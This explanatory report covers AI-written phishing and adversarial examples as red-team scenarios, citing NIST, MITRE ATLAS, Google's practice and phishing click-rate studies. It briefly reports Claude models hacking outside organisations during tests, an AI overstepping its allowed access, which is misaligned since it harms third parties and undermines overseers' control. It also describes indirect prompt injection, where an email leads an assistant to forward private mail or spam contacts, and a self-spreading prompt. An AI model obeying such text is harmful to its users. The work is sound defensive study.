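# AI-generated phishing and adversarial examples as attack scenarios in security red teaming

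## Red team exercises and the two kinds of attack

In a red team exercise, an organisation authorises a group, the red team, to attack its systems within set limits so that it can learn how well it resists, detects and responds to attackers. Computer security has relied on such exercises for decades, and they now include two kinds of attack that involve artificial intelligence. One is phishing with messages that a language model writes. The other uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that a machine-learning model misjudges them while they still serve the attacker's purpose.

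### What a red team does

The term "red team" comes from military war games, which in the United States pitted "blue teams" against enemy "red teams", according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Computer security uses the same colours. The blue team is the group that defends, typically over a long period, in a realistic setting and under set rules, according to the glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

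A red team's goal is usually some harm to the organisation, and attacking its computers is a means to that goal. NIST's entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A team might therefore try to move money out of the payroll account or read the chief executive's mail. It may also target people. NIST's guidance, as reproduced on the compliance site ATO Pathways, includes attempts by email, by telephone, in conversation and by looking over someone's shoulder. Phishing can therefore be part of these exercises whether a person or an AI writes the message.

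Before the attack starts, the team and its host agree on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. They also agree on rules of engagement, the written limits of the exercise: targets, permitted actions, data handling and when to stop. The purpose is defensive. According to NIST's entry *red team*, the team should demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, so an attack that the blue team catches is also a useful result.

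The Center for Internet Security (CIS) distinguishes red team exercises from two similar kinds of test in Control 18 of its security guidance. A vulnerability test only checks for known weaknesses and is mostly automated. A penetration test also exploits the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get and what data or business processes would be affected. A red team exercise exploits weaknesses too, but the team copies the tactics of a specific adversary or category of adversaries.

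If a company's mail server runs out-of-date software, a vulnerability scan lists the server, and a penetration tester breaks into it and reports which files were within reach. A red team imitating a gang of payroll thieves may instead ignore the server and telephone the accounts department, if that is how such gangs usually work, to see whether anyone there raises the alarm.

Adversary emulation means copying a particular attacker's goals, resources and habits. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call it the defining feature of red teaming. Part of their reason is that exercises are expensive and a large organisation has many ways in, so a team does best to look for the weaknesses that a real attacker would be most likely to use. Some exercises use a generic attacker instead, which NIST's definition of a red team allows because it requires only "a potential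 adversary".

Emulation makes the result more relevant but narrower. An exercise that closely copies the payroll thieves reveals little about how the company would fare against a foreign intelligence service. The text on penetration testing in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* also describes testers as judging a system's resistance within limits of time, resources and skills. A real attacker's limits are seldom the same.

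### Red teams and benchmarks

The vocabulary is looser for AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines red teaming "in the AI context" as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The definition doesn't require a particular attacker, an organisation under attack or a blue team. The taxonomy also lists several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which testers run against a model to get a score they can compare across models. One of those listed, HarmBench, covers jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions.

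*Reality Check* (2025) contrasts static benchmarks with red teaming, which can simulate how people will use or abuse a system. Automation has weakened that contrast, because software can now run thousands of attacks on a model and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, and examines when a success rate counts as a measurement. The rate means little unless the tester also reports the goal, the attacker's level of access and the number of tries.

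*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that AI companies miss much of the purpose of red teaming if they only attack finished products. Red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a proposed plan.

The two traditions have also worked separately. Sinha and colleagues compared 69 papers on cyber red teams with 99 on AI red teams, all from an earlier review. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported planning with the host before the exercise or scanning its systems. The literature therefore has a gap where a company's staff, software and models interact, though these counts cover only published papers, and confidential work for paying clients may differ.

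Some researchers would keep AI testing separate from cybersecurity. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that treating its testing as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it involves AI or ordinary software. This is persuasive as a guide to what real attackers will do, but it does not settle who should do the testing, since finding the easiest route into a system that contains a model may take expertise from both fields.

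### Phishing

Phishing is an attempt to get someone to reveal information or do something by sending them a message that looks trustworthy. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to its recipient, using details such as the person's employer or interests, and often poses as a friend or colleague.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) explains why spear phishing used to be rarer than generic phishing. Spear phishing works better per message, but the attacker has to pick a worthwhile target, research that person's social and professional circle, and write something plausible. Generic phishing fails nearly every time and makes money through volume. Attackers therefore faced a trade-off between scale and effectiveness. The paper predicts that AI will ease this trade-off by automating the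 research and writing, and that attackers might no longer even need to speak the victim's language.

A phishing drill is a harmless imitation of a phishing message that an organisation sends to its own staff. It is usually scored by the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. A red team exercise can use the same message for a different purpose. The drill tests the staff, so it ends at the click, while the red team uses the click as an early step towards a target such as the payroll account. A fall in the click rate from 10 per cent to 5 is an improvement for the drill's manager, but in a company of a thousand people about fifty would still click, and the red team may need only one of them.

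### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a road sign. Brundage and colleagues describe an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed. A person still sees a stop sign, but the model in a self-driving car might classify the image as something else entirely. The model may still classify other signs correctly, but the attacker has found an input that it classifies differently than a person would.

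In image research, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. In security, it must instead respect what Vassilev and colleagues describe as the constraints of the application. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has altered it, and a phishing page must still look enough like the bank's page to deceive someone. This is why the second half of the definition requires the input to keep serving the attacker's purpose. Getting a harmful input past a model meant to detect it is called evasion.

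Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances of evasion to 1988 work by Kearns and Li. In 2004 other researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the simple linear classifiers in email spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples, one of them for the deep neural networks that classify images.

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. White-box attackers know the model's internals, such as its structure and training data. Black-box attackers see only the model's answers to their inputs. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge; for example, they may know the model's design but not the numerical values it learned in training. Few outsiders would have white-box access to a company's detector. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers assume it anyway, mainly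 to see how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. This is a sensible way to test a defence but a much weaker way to predict the attacks a company will soon face, since the black-box case is closer to most attackers' real position.

### AI as the attacker's tool and as the target

In AI-generated phishing, the attacker uses AI to deceive a person, while in an adversarial example attack, the AI system is the target. The second kind of attack may not require the attacker to use AI at all, since a few stickers on a sign or a cropped image can sometimes fool a classifier. Red teams should treat staff training and more robust classifiers as separate defenses, because neither protects against the other kind of attack.

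The two roles come together in ordinary office email. Many organisations use machine learning to filter incoming email, so a machine-written phishing message has to get past a model before it can deceive a person. Brundage and colleagues warned that such defences can enlarge the attack surface, because designers had paid little attention to attackers who expect them. If the message gets through simply because it reads like normal business correspondence, that is an ordinary filtering error, but if the attacker has reworked it to get past the filter, it is also an adversarial example.

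The arithmetic of the combined attack is simple:

share of sent messages that earn a click = share delivered × click rate among those delivered

If a filter lets through one message in ten, and one in five people who receive such a message clicks, then one in fifty of the messages sent gets a click. A drill in which the organisation sets its filter to let everything through measures only the click rate, and a laboratory test of the filter measures only the rate at which messages get through. Both rates need to come from the same messages. Rates from separate studies can't safely be multiplied, because the changes that get a message past a filter may make it less convincing to a reader.

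More recently, the two kinds of attack have also overlapped in AI assistants that summarise or answer a person's mail. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so text in an incoming message can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and describe an email that causes an assistant to forward private messages to the attacker or send similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Their taxonomy separates it from evasion because the model misuses its user's tools rather than just misclassifying an input. For a red team, that distinction matters less than the similarity, since in both cases a model mishandles an incoming email. With prompt injection, however, the attacker may not need a person to click on anything.

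Attackers can also use phishing to reach a model. In October 2020, Microsoft and the non-profit MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a forerunner of the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Microsoft reported at the time that attackers of machine-learning systems combined adversarial techniques with traditional ones such as phishing. It had also surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

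### The 2018 proposal

The case for including both kinds of attack in red team exercises goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. One of its four main recommendations was that AI researchers should borrow proven practices from fields such as computer security. It gave extensive red teaming as an example of a practice clearly worth borrowing, and an appendix identified two areas as particularly suitable for it: AI-enabled cyber offence and defence, and adversarial machine learning.

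Brundage and colleagues gave a separate reason for exercises on each kind of attack. Many of the fears about AI-enabled cyberattacks were hypothetical, and exercises could show how much skill an attack or a defence required and how well it worked in practice. Their model was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves, but they wanted a wider range of attacks that included social engineering (manipulating people). In adversarial machine learning, many papers had already demonstrated weaknesses, but systematic testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun.

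The appendix also listed open questions. It was unclear whether red teams could find most of the serious vulnerabilities or whether there was too much to attack, who should run the exercises, and what would give them a reason to. Another question was what skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how many people have them, which, according to the appendix, should shape the threat model. Other questions were what the history of red teaming could teach, how to get organisations to act on the findings, whether the practice would carry over to physical and political threats, and how to share lessons with other potential victims without giving methods to attackers.

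Three years later, some of these questions had partial answers. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, found that AI red teams were mostly inside large industry and government labs, and that organisations still rarely shared their experience with one another. They suggested that independent third parties could run the exercises, which would also ease worries about competitors cooperating too closely. The question about attackers' skills, which matters most for interpreting an exercise's results, remained open.

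In 2018 there was little to compare those results with. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, and pointed out that a successful phishing campaign may leave no clear sign of whether people or machines carried it out. By 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that real attackers were starting to use AI to assist with or automate parts of their operations. A red team that gets a tenth of a company's staff to click a phishing link, or gets a malicious file past the company's detector, does so with its own knowledge and time and the company's permission, so it is unclear how well its success predicts a real attacker's chances.

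## How the scenarios are designed: frameworks and guidance

What planners decide before an exercise starts largely determines how much it reveals about real attackers. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes how Google's AI red team makes these decisions. Fabian directs red teaming at Google, so this is an insider's account. It gives no success rates, so it is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence that the method works.

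### Choosing the adversary and the goal

Google's team first defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The adversaries it imitates include government hackers, criminals, hacktivists and malicious insiders. The team then works out what such an attacker might target and what steps the attack would take. A team that starts from a favourite technique instead will tend to look for a target that suits the technique, whether or not a real attacker would choose it.

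The choice of adversary usually determines the goal. A fraud gang, for example, wants money, and getting a message past the mail filter is only a step towards it. Fabian and Rosenblatt similarly say that an AI model by itself is rarely an attractive target, unless the attacker wants to steal its weights (the numerical values it learned in training). They say most security problems appear only after a company builds the model into a product that can read sensitive information or take actions.

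Planners of ordinary security exercises can model their adversary on many past breaches. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that real attacks on AI systems are still rare, so Google's team combines reports from the company's threat intelligence groups with recent research and also prepares for attacks nobody has yet seen. Some of its scenarios must therefore be partly speculative. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models if they are comprehensive and grounded in reality, and if the exercise follows them accurately. The final report should still say which kind of adversary the team imitated, because imitating a known gang gives stronger evidence of present danger than imitating a hypothetical future one.

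### Stating knowledge and access

The threat model must also state what the attacker knows and can reach. In November 2026 NIST published a draft new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, with Maia Hamin as the named author. The draft classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and planners can use these as headings in the threat model. For an attack on a mail filter, knowledge might include which product the company uses. Capabilities might include how many messages the attacker can send and whether the attacker can tell which ones arrived.

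Some attacks on AI require access that an outsider would first have to gain. Google's AI red team sometimes works with the company's traditional red team, which may break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack from there. An organization with less time could reasonably grant the access instead, but the exercise would then show what an attacker could do from inside and would not test how likely an attacker is to get in.

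Sinha and colleagues recommend making the threat model as specific as possible and keeping to it. They report criticism of jailbreak research that left the threat model implicit, or that never considered whether an attacker could get the same content another way, such as through a web search. The same check applies to email scenarios. If a fraud gang could get paid by phoning the accounts department, a scenario in which it spends weeks studying the mail filter needs some justification.

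### Choosing techniques: MITRE ATLAS

Once the adversary is clear, planners can look for techniques in MITRE ATLAS, whose name stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, as MITRE (2023) explains in a fact sheet. ATLAS has the following main parts:

- A tactic is something the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold.
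- A technique is a method of achieving it.
- A case study traces one attack through the techniques that it used.
- A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics in MITRE ATLAS come from ATT&CK, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the levels of access an attacker can have, from querying a public service to holding the model's weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, including making adversarial examples. Planners can therefore use both attacks in the same sequence, starting with phishing to get a foothold and later using an adversarial example against a model.

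ATLAS is a less complete guide to AI-written phishing because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems. When the target is an employee and only the attacker is using AI, planners also need ATT&CK and current intelligence about fraud. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes ATLAS and ATT&CK as complementary and reports that MITRE had synchronised their updates.

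The catalogue has grown quickly since 2021, when MITRE relaunched the 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix as ATLAS. It contained 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The May 2026 release had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026) and, by CyberDefenders' count, 57 case studies. Part of the recent growth comes from a project with companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that this project contributed more than 20 case studies and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. So the growth reflects how much effort people put into documenting attacks as well as how many attacks occur.

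MITRE's case studies include demonstrations, so their number is not a count of crimes, although CyberDefenders describes all of them as real attacks on real systems. Slides by Liaghati and Baker (2024) show that MITRE labels a malicious attack by an adversary an "Incident" and red teaming or a real-world demonstration an "Exercise." One of their examples of an exercise is a self-spreading prompt that researchers designed to travel between AI email assistants.

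Since September 2025 MITRE has also labelled each technique by its maturity, meaning the level of evidence behind its use. The MITRE release notes define three levels:

| Label | Evidence behind the technique |
|---|---|
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real-world incident |

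A planner who wants to imitate present-day attackers should start with the realized techniques, and one preparing for future attackers has reason to include the others. The evidence for the middle label, "demonstrated", comes from red teams. If a red team chooses a technique because it has that label and then succeeds with it, the success is further evidence that red teams can use the technique, but not that criminals do. Even "realized" means only that some attacker has used the technique somewhere, perhaps against a very different system.

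### What Arsenal was for

In March 2023 MITRE and Microsoft announced Arsenal, a plug-in that connected ATLAS to two existing tools, Microsoft's Counterfit and MITRE's CALDERA. Counterfit was a library of attacks on machine-learning models, and CALDERA automated the behaviour of a chosen adversary. MITRE (2023) said Arsenal would let security staff emulate attacks on systems containing machine learning without a deep background in the subject. Charles Clancy of MITRE said other automated tools were better suited to research on specific weaknesses in a model than to the threats it would face inside a company's network.

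Arsenal started with only a few adversary profiles, based on public information. This was a limitation because automating a technique does not show that a particular attacker would use it. The work has since moved towards language models. Cunningham and Dotter describe new emulation scenarios that began with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and further CALDERA plug-ins that were still being planned in May 2026.

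### Rules of engagement

Google's AI red team has few limits on what it may target but must follow strict rules about its methods. Fabian and Rosenblatt say its exercises stay within systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. The team may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone, and it may not access real customer data, even when it finds a flaw that would expose some. Instead, it sets up synthetic accounts to attack.

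Other organisations may find the ownership rule harder to follow. A company that rents its mail filter from a supplier can't authorise an attack on the supplier's systems, so it needs the supplier's permission or a separate copy of the filter. A loose boundary can let a test reach other organisations' systems. In July 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Claude models with accidental internet access had hacked outside systems during security evaluations.

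Synthetic accounts also make a test less realistic. They work well for testing whether an AI assistant will leak a document, because the assistant treats a synthetic mailbox much like any other. But testers can't use them to learn whether an employee would believe a phishing message, since no employee is behind the account.

Testing real employees involves deceiving them. Leaders can authorise the exercise, but recipients can't consent to a particular message without spoiling the test. A partial solution is to tell all staff in advance that such exercises happen, what data the team may collect and how the organisation will use the results, without giving dates. The rules can also exclude messages that play on fears about illness, family or dismissal. This makes the exercise slightly less realistic, because a real criminal might use such fears, but it spares staff harm that the organisation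 would have caused. For similar reasons, reports to management should give results by department or for the whole company, without naming the people who clicked.

Spear phishing also requires the red team to collect personal details about employees. If the team uses a language model that runs on an outside company's servers, the employer may be sending those details to a third party. The rules should therefore specify which sources the team may search, where the details may go and when the team must delete them. They should also cover the filter's records, which may include genuine mail from customers unaware of the exercise.

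Sinha and colleagues list reasonable legal protection for good-faith testers among the host's duties, and note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often give security researchers no such protection. A host's permission to send a phishing message does not bind the provider of the model that writes it, so the red team may also need the provider's agreement.

### Success and detection

Sinha and colleagues propose a division of duties in which the host uses the rules of engagement to define the outcomes it wants and the evidence the team should deliver. Planners should define success at the same time, because almost any exercise produces something that looks like a success afterwards. Without an agreed goal, the red team can count a message reaching an inbox, someone opening it, or a recipient replying with a question as a success.

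Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI with social engineering because a model behaves probabilistically and an attacker can keep probing until the model makes a mistake. An attack that fails once may work on a later attempt, so a plan that sets no limit on attempts favours the attacker.

The plan should also list what the defenders ought to notice at each stage. Google's red team keeps a detailed activity log and, after the exercise, compares it with what the blue team detected and missed. The log also creates an audit trail and helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack. These uses can conflict, since defenders who can read the log during the exercise no longer have to detect anything. One solution is to give the log to a small group outside the blue team. This group can check alarms against the log and reveal the exercise if the defenders are about to do something disruptive,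 such as shutting down the mail system.

### An example: a mail filter and the staff behind it

Suppose that a building company pays hundreds of suppliers by bank transfer. It has a machine-learning mail filter, and it wants to know how well the filter and the accounts staff together would resist a fraud gang. The planners might agree on the following:

- **Adversary and goal:** The adversary is a criminal gang that wants to redirect a supplier's payments. In the exercise, the red team succeeds if an employee approves new bank details for a fictitious supplier. No money moves.
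- **Knowledge and access:** The gang knows only what is public. It can send email from outside, but it can't see the filter's decisions.
- **Techniques:** The team uses tailored messages written with a language model and may revise them once. It may not telephone anyone or impersonate a real supplier.
- **Limits:** The team sends 200 messages over two weeks. It stops if a real supplier becomes involved or a real attack begins.
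- **Detection:** The filter should hold suspicious messages. Staff should report those that arrive, and the security desk should then remove the other copies within an hour. The accounts department should confirm any change of bank details through a contact that it already has on file.

Now suppose that the filter stops 180 messages and delivers 20, and that four of the 20 recipients follow the link. The meaning of these invented figures depends on the threat model:

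| Threat model | Filter: 20 of 200 messages delivered | Staff: 4 of 20 recipients click |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with public knowledge only | A rough guide to what this kind of gang could get through | A rough guide to how staff treat messages that this filter misses |
| Outsider who can test messages on a similar filter | More reassuring, because a better-prepared attacker did no better | Specific to messages reworked for the filter, which may be less convincing |
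| Attacker with white-box access | Close to a worst case, and a poor forecast of ordinary fraud | Also specific to messages reworked for the filter |
| Intruder using a colleague's real account | Little about the filter's defence against outside mail | A measure of trust in colleagues more than of alertness to strangers |
| Host switches the filter off for the test | No information, because every message arrives | Not comparable, because staff also see messages the filter would have stopped |

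In the last row's drill, the host would deliver all 200 messages, so the planners would have to calculate the click rate from 200 recipients.

If a competent team with white-box access fails to get past the filter, a weaker attacker using similar methods will probably fail too. If that team succeeds, that is little evidence that the weaker attacker would. When a team that knows only what is public succeeds, its success is a warning that stronger attackers could too, but its failure doesn't show that the filter would stop them.

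The planned detection points matter just as much. Four clicks may do no harm if one recipient reports the message within ten minutes and the security desk removes the remaining copies. But if none of the four people who clicked reports it and the accounts department approves the new bank details without checking, the company has a serious problem, even though its filter stopped nine messages in ten. If the filter had stopped all 200, the planners would have learned nothing about the staff. They can agree in advance that the host will then deliver a second batch by hand, and report the two batches separately.

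### Should AI red teaming be a branch of cyber red teaming?

The example uses cyber red teaming methods throughout, although one of its targets is an AI model. Sinha and colleagues argue that this should be normal, and that the field should treat AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Cyber teams already know how to build threat models, agree on rules with a host and report what they find. They also have well-maintained tools, whereas most AI red teaming tools are research code. AI specialists would contribute knowledge of failures that ordinary software doesn't have.

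Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination. Researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and disclosed it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination could have prevented this. Ordinary software security has procedures for disclosing flaws to everyone affected, so the example supports their argument, but we can't tell from one case how often such procedures would help.

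A stronger objection to a merger is that many AI weaknesses have no known fix. A small code change often fixes a software flaw, but researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade with little progress. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also has long-lived flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The usual response is to block specific known attacks, make others harder to carry out and add layers of defence. For the building company, that would mean keeping the check on new bank details however good the filter becomes.

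Google's practice supports part of the argument. Its AI and traditional red teams share ideas and skills, and Fabian and Rosenblatt consider this combination critical for realistic exercises. But Google also keeps a dedicated AI red team, which suggests that an organisation can get much of the benefit if its teams cooperate without merging. The case for cyber methods is also weaker when the harm falls outside the organisation. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teaming mainly concerns harm to organisations, and they advise teams to bring in psychologists or other experts when an AI system might affect its users' mental health. That reservation hardly applies to phishing or to attacks on a company's filter, because these target the organisation itself.

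Subhabrata Majumdar, Brian Pendleton and Abhishek Gupta make a related criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the people, software and institutions around them. They propose keeping tests of the model, which they call micro-level red teaming, and adding macro-level red teaming of the whole system. The macro level covers seven stages of the system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

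At the building company, a red team taking this wider view might ask during design whether staff will become less careful because they trust the filter. During maintenance, it might check whether the filter has become less accurate as fraudsters change their style, and at retirement it might ask what happens to the old mail used to train the filter. A laboratory test of the filter would miss all of these issues. Fabian and Rosenblatt similarly observe that most problems appear after a model becomes part of a product.

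But several of these questions are ordinary risk management, and a team can answer them without playing an attacker. If red teaming includes every critical question about a system from conception to disposal, it becomes hard to say when a team has finished or how well it did. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework and recommendations, but no trial showing that macro-level work finds more serious problems for the same effort. Narrow tests also have a practical advantage, because when a combined exercise fails, a separate test of the filter can help show whether the filter or the staff need attention.

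Majumdar and colleagues themselves warn that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend on complex social settings. This difficulty seems manageable for phishing and adversarial examples. Red teams have long used phishing, even though its results are uncertain because people respond differently to the same message. An attack on a probabilistic filter needs more attempts and more careful reporting, but the adversary, the rules and the goal can stay the same.

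### Threat-led testing in finance

Financial regulators already have formal testing schemes that could include such scenarios. In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, which tests financial firms against realistic attacks. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for similar tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing on live production systems, generally at least every three years.

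In these schemes, testers build their scenarios from intelligence about the attackers who threaten a particular firm. DORA's definition of the test refers to the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors. It does not mention AI, but it does not exclude attacks that use AI or attacks on a model that supports a critical function. AI-written phishing would probably be easier to justify than an adversarial example, since phishing is already a common way into firms and the language model changes only how the attacker produces the message. An adversarial example against a bank's fraud detector would need intelligence that someone is likely to try it.

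## Experiments that sent AI-written phishing to people

Several teams have sent harmless phishing messages written by language models to university staff, company employees or paid volunteers, and measured how many people clicked. The results differ on whether models or people write more effective messages, and much of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed.

### Personalised messages at a German university

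*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested personalised messages on staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig. The experiment covered 7,741 email addresses and was part of the university's regular phishing training. For each address, the researchers' software searched the web, and language models condensed the results into a short profile of the person. A model then picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email to suit the profile. The researchers wrote the personalised emails only with open models that they could run on their own hardware, partly to meet the university's privacy requirements and partly because an attacker who wants to stay hidden might do the same.

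The searches found information about 4,010 people. A model wrote personalised messages to 3,310 of them. A senior security researcher wrote to another 100 using the same information, spending five minutes per person on research and two on writing. The remaining 600, and the 3,731 people the searches found nothing about, each received one of two generic messages. One was a password-reset email that followed a template from the university's earlier drills. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey.

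| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic messages together had a click rate of 3.9 per cent. Czybik and colleagues, who presented the study at USENIX Security in August 2026, report a rate of 10.0 per cent for model-personalised messages because they divided clicks by the number of messages sent. Dividing by the number delivered, as they did for the other rates, gives 10.4 per cent.

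They also report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. That factor matches the ratio of the click rate for all personalised messages (10.8 per cent), including the 99 that the researcher wrote, to the rate for all generic ones (3.9 per cent). For the model's messages alone, the factor is about 2.6.

Even 2.6 is probably too high an estimate of what personalisation adds, because the two groups differed. Everyone who received a personalised message had some public information online, but most of those who received a generic message had none. People with public information also clicked more often on the generic messages (5.9 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for those without). The fairest comparison is therefore within the group of 4,010, where the team chose at random who would get a generic message. In that group, 10.4 per cent clicked on the model's personalised messages and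 5.9 per cent on the generic ones, a factor of about 1.8.

Part of that remaining gap may come from the topic. The personalised emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Some people may have clicked because a conference invitation is more appealing than a password reset, regardless of any personal details in the email. Topic is less of a problem when comparing the model with the researcher, since both used the same invented senders and wrote about similar topics.

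More information about a person did not make the model's messages more effective. The click rate was 12.7 per cent for people with short profiles, 12.1 per cent for those with medium ones and 6.3 per cent for those with long ones. Generic messages got ten clicks from 183 deliveries in each of the short-profile and long-profile groups, which gives little support to the idea that people with a large online presence are more careful. After comparing the wording of the profiles and the emails, Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model stayed close to the few facts in short profiles, but paraphrased more when profiles were long and drifted away from the person's actual interests.

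A week before the experiment's first messages, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming, sent them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. This probably reduced clicking. But the university also raised the rates by putting the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the filter stopped none of the messages.

Czybik and colleagues treat the model's rate as a lower bound, because a determined attacker could use a stronger model and would give no warning. They treat the researcher's 24.2 per cent as an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve. The lower bound is reasonable for this university, but the upper bound is doubtful because people could write more effective emails than one researcher did in seven minutes each, and future models may outperform people.

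### Volunteers and a frontier model

An earlier experiment found much higher rates, and the model and the experts did equally well. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a five-dollar gift card or a donation. Participants gave their university affiliation and field of study, which the recruiters said they would use to send "targeted marketing emails". The recruiters explained the deception afterwards.

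The team divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25:

| Group | Message | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, reworked until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One carefully written email for the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated | An individual email to each person, researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same process, with a person able to correct each email | 56% |

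GPT-4o did the background research for the AI-written emails by searching and browsing the web, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2024, wrote the emails. The research was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of participants and was about the wrong person for 4 per cent. Human help made little difference. People changed the text of about half the emails in the last group, but three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

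After the experiment, the team asked participants why they had or had not trusted the message. About 40 per cent of the replies in the two AI groups mentioned relevant personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group and none in the control group. So people noticed the personalisation, even though the expert's less personal email got as many clicks.

Heiding and colleagues consider this a marked improvement on the year before, when models needed human help to match experts. They base that comparison partly on *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which Heiding and partly different co-authors tested GPT-4 against a human method for writing phishing emails. According to Czybik and colleagues, the experiment had 112 participants, and click rates reached up to 44 per cent for GPT-4's emails and up to 79 per cent for the human-written ones. The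 journal article *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026) reports on the same 101 participants as the 2024 paper, so it does not independently confirm the tie.

### Why the two results differ

Overall click rates differed mainly because of who the recipients were and what they expected. Participants in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues had signed up to receive emails suited to their interests. Clicking on a relevant offer is fairly reasonable for someone who has agreed to receive targeted marketing, so it is weak evidence that the same person would fall for an unexpected message at work. The recipients in Braunschweig had not volunteered and had all been given a reason to be suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite a field experiment by Baillon and others in which people who had received no warning clicked more often.

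Heiding and colleagues argue that their true click rates could be even higher, since only 60 of the 101 participants claimed their reward within a week or clicked, and some of the others may never have read the email. That is possible, but because a click counted as activity, excluding the inactive participants would raise the click rate even if all of them had read the email and ignored it.

The model probably tied with the experts in the 2024 study but lost badly to the researcher in Braunschweig because the experts' email was less personal than the researcher's. Neither of the differences above explains the results. The experts wrote a single email about interdisciplinary research posts that could suit all 25 people in their group, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person. In Braunschweig, the researcher also wrote to each person individually, using the same information as the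 model, and got more than twice the model's click rate.

Heiding and colleagues researched four people by hand and wrote each an individual email, which took about 34 minutes per person. They did this only to measure the time, so the experiment has no click rate for fully personalized emails written by experts.

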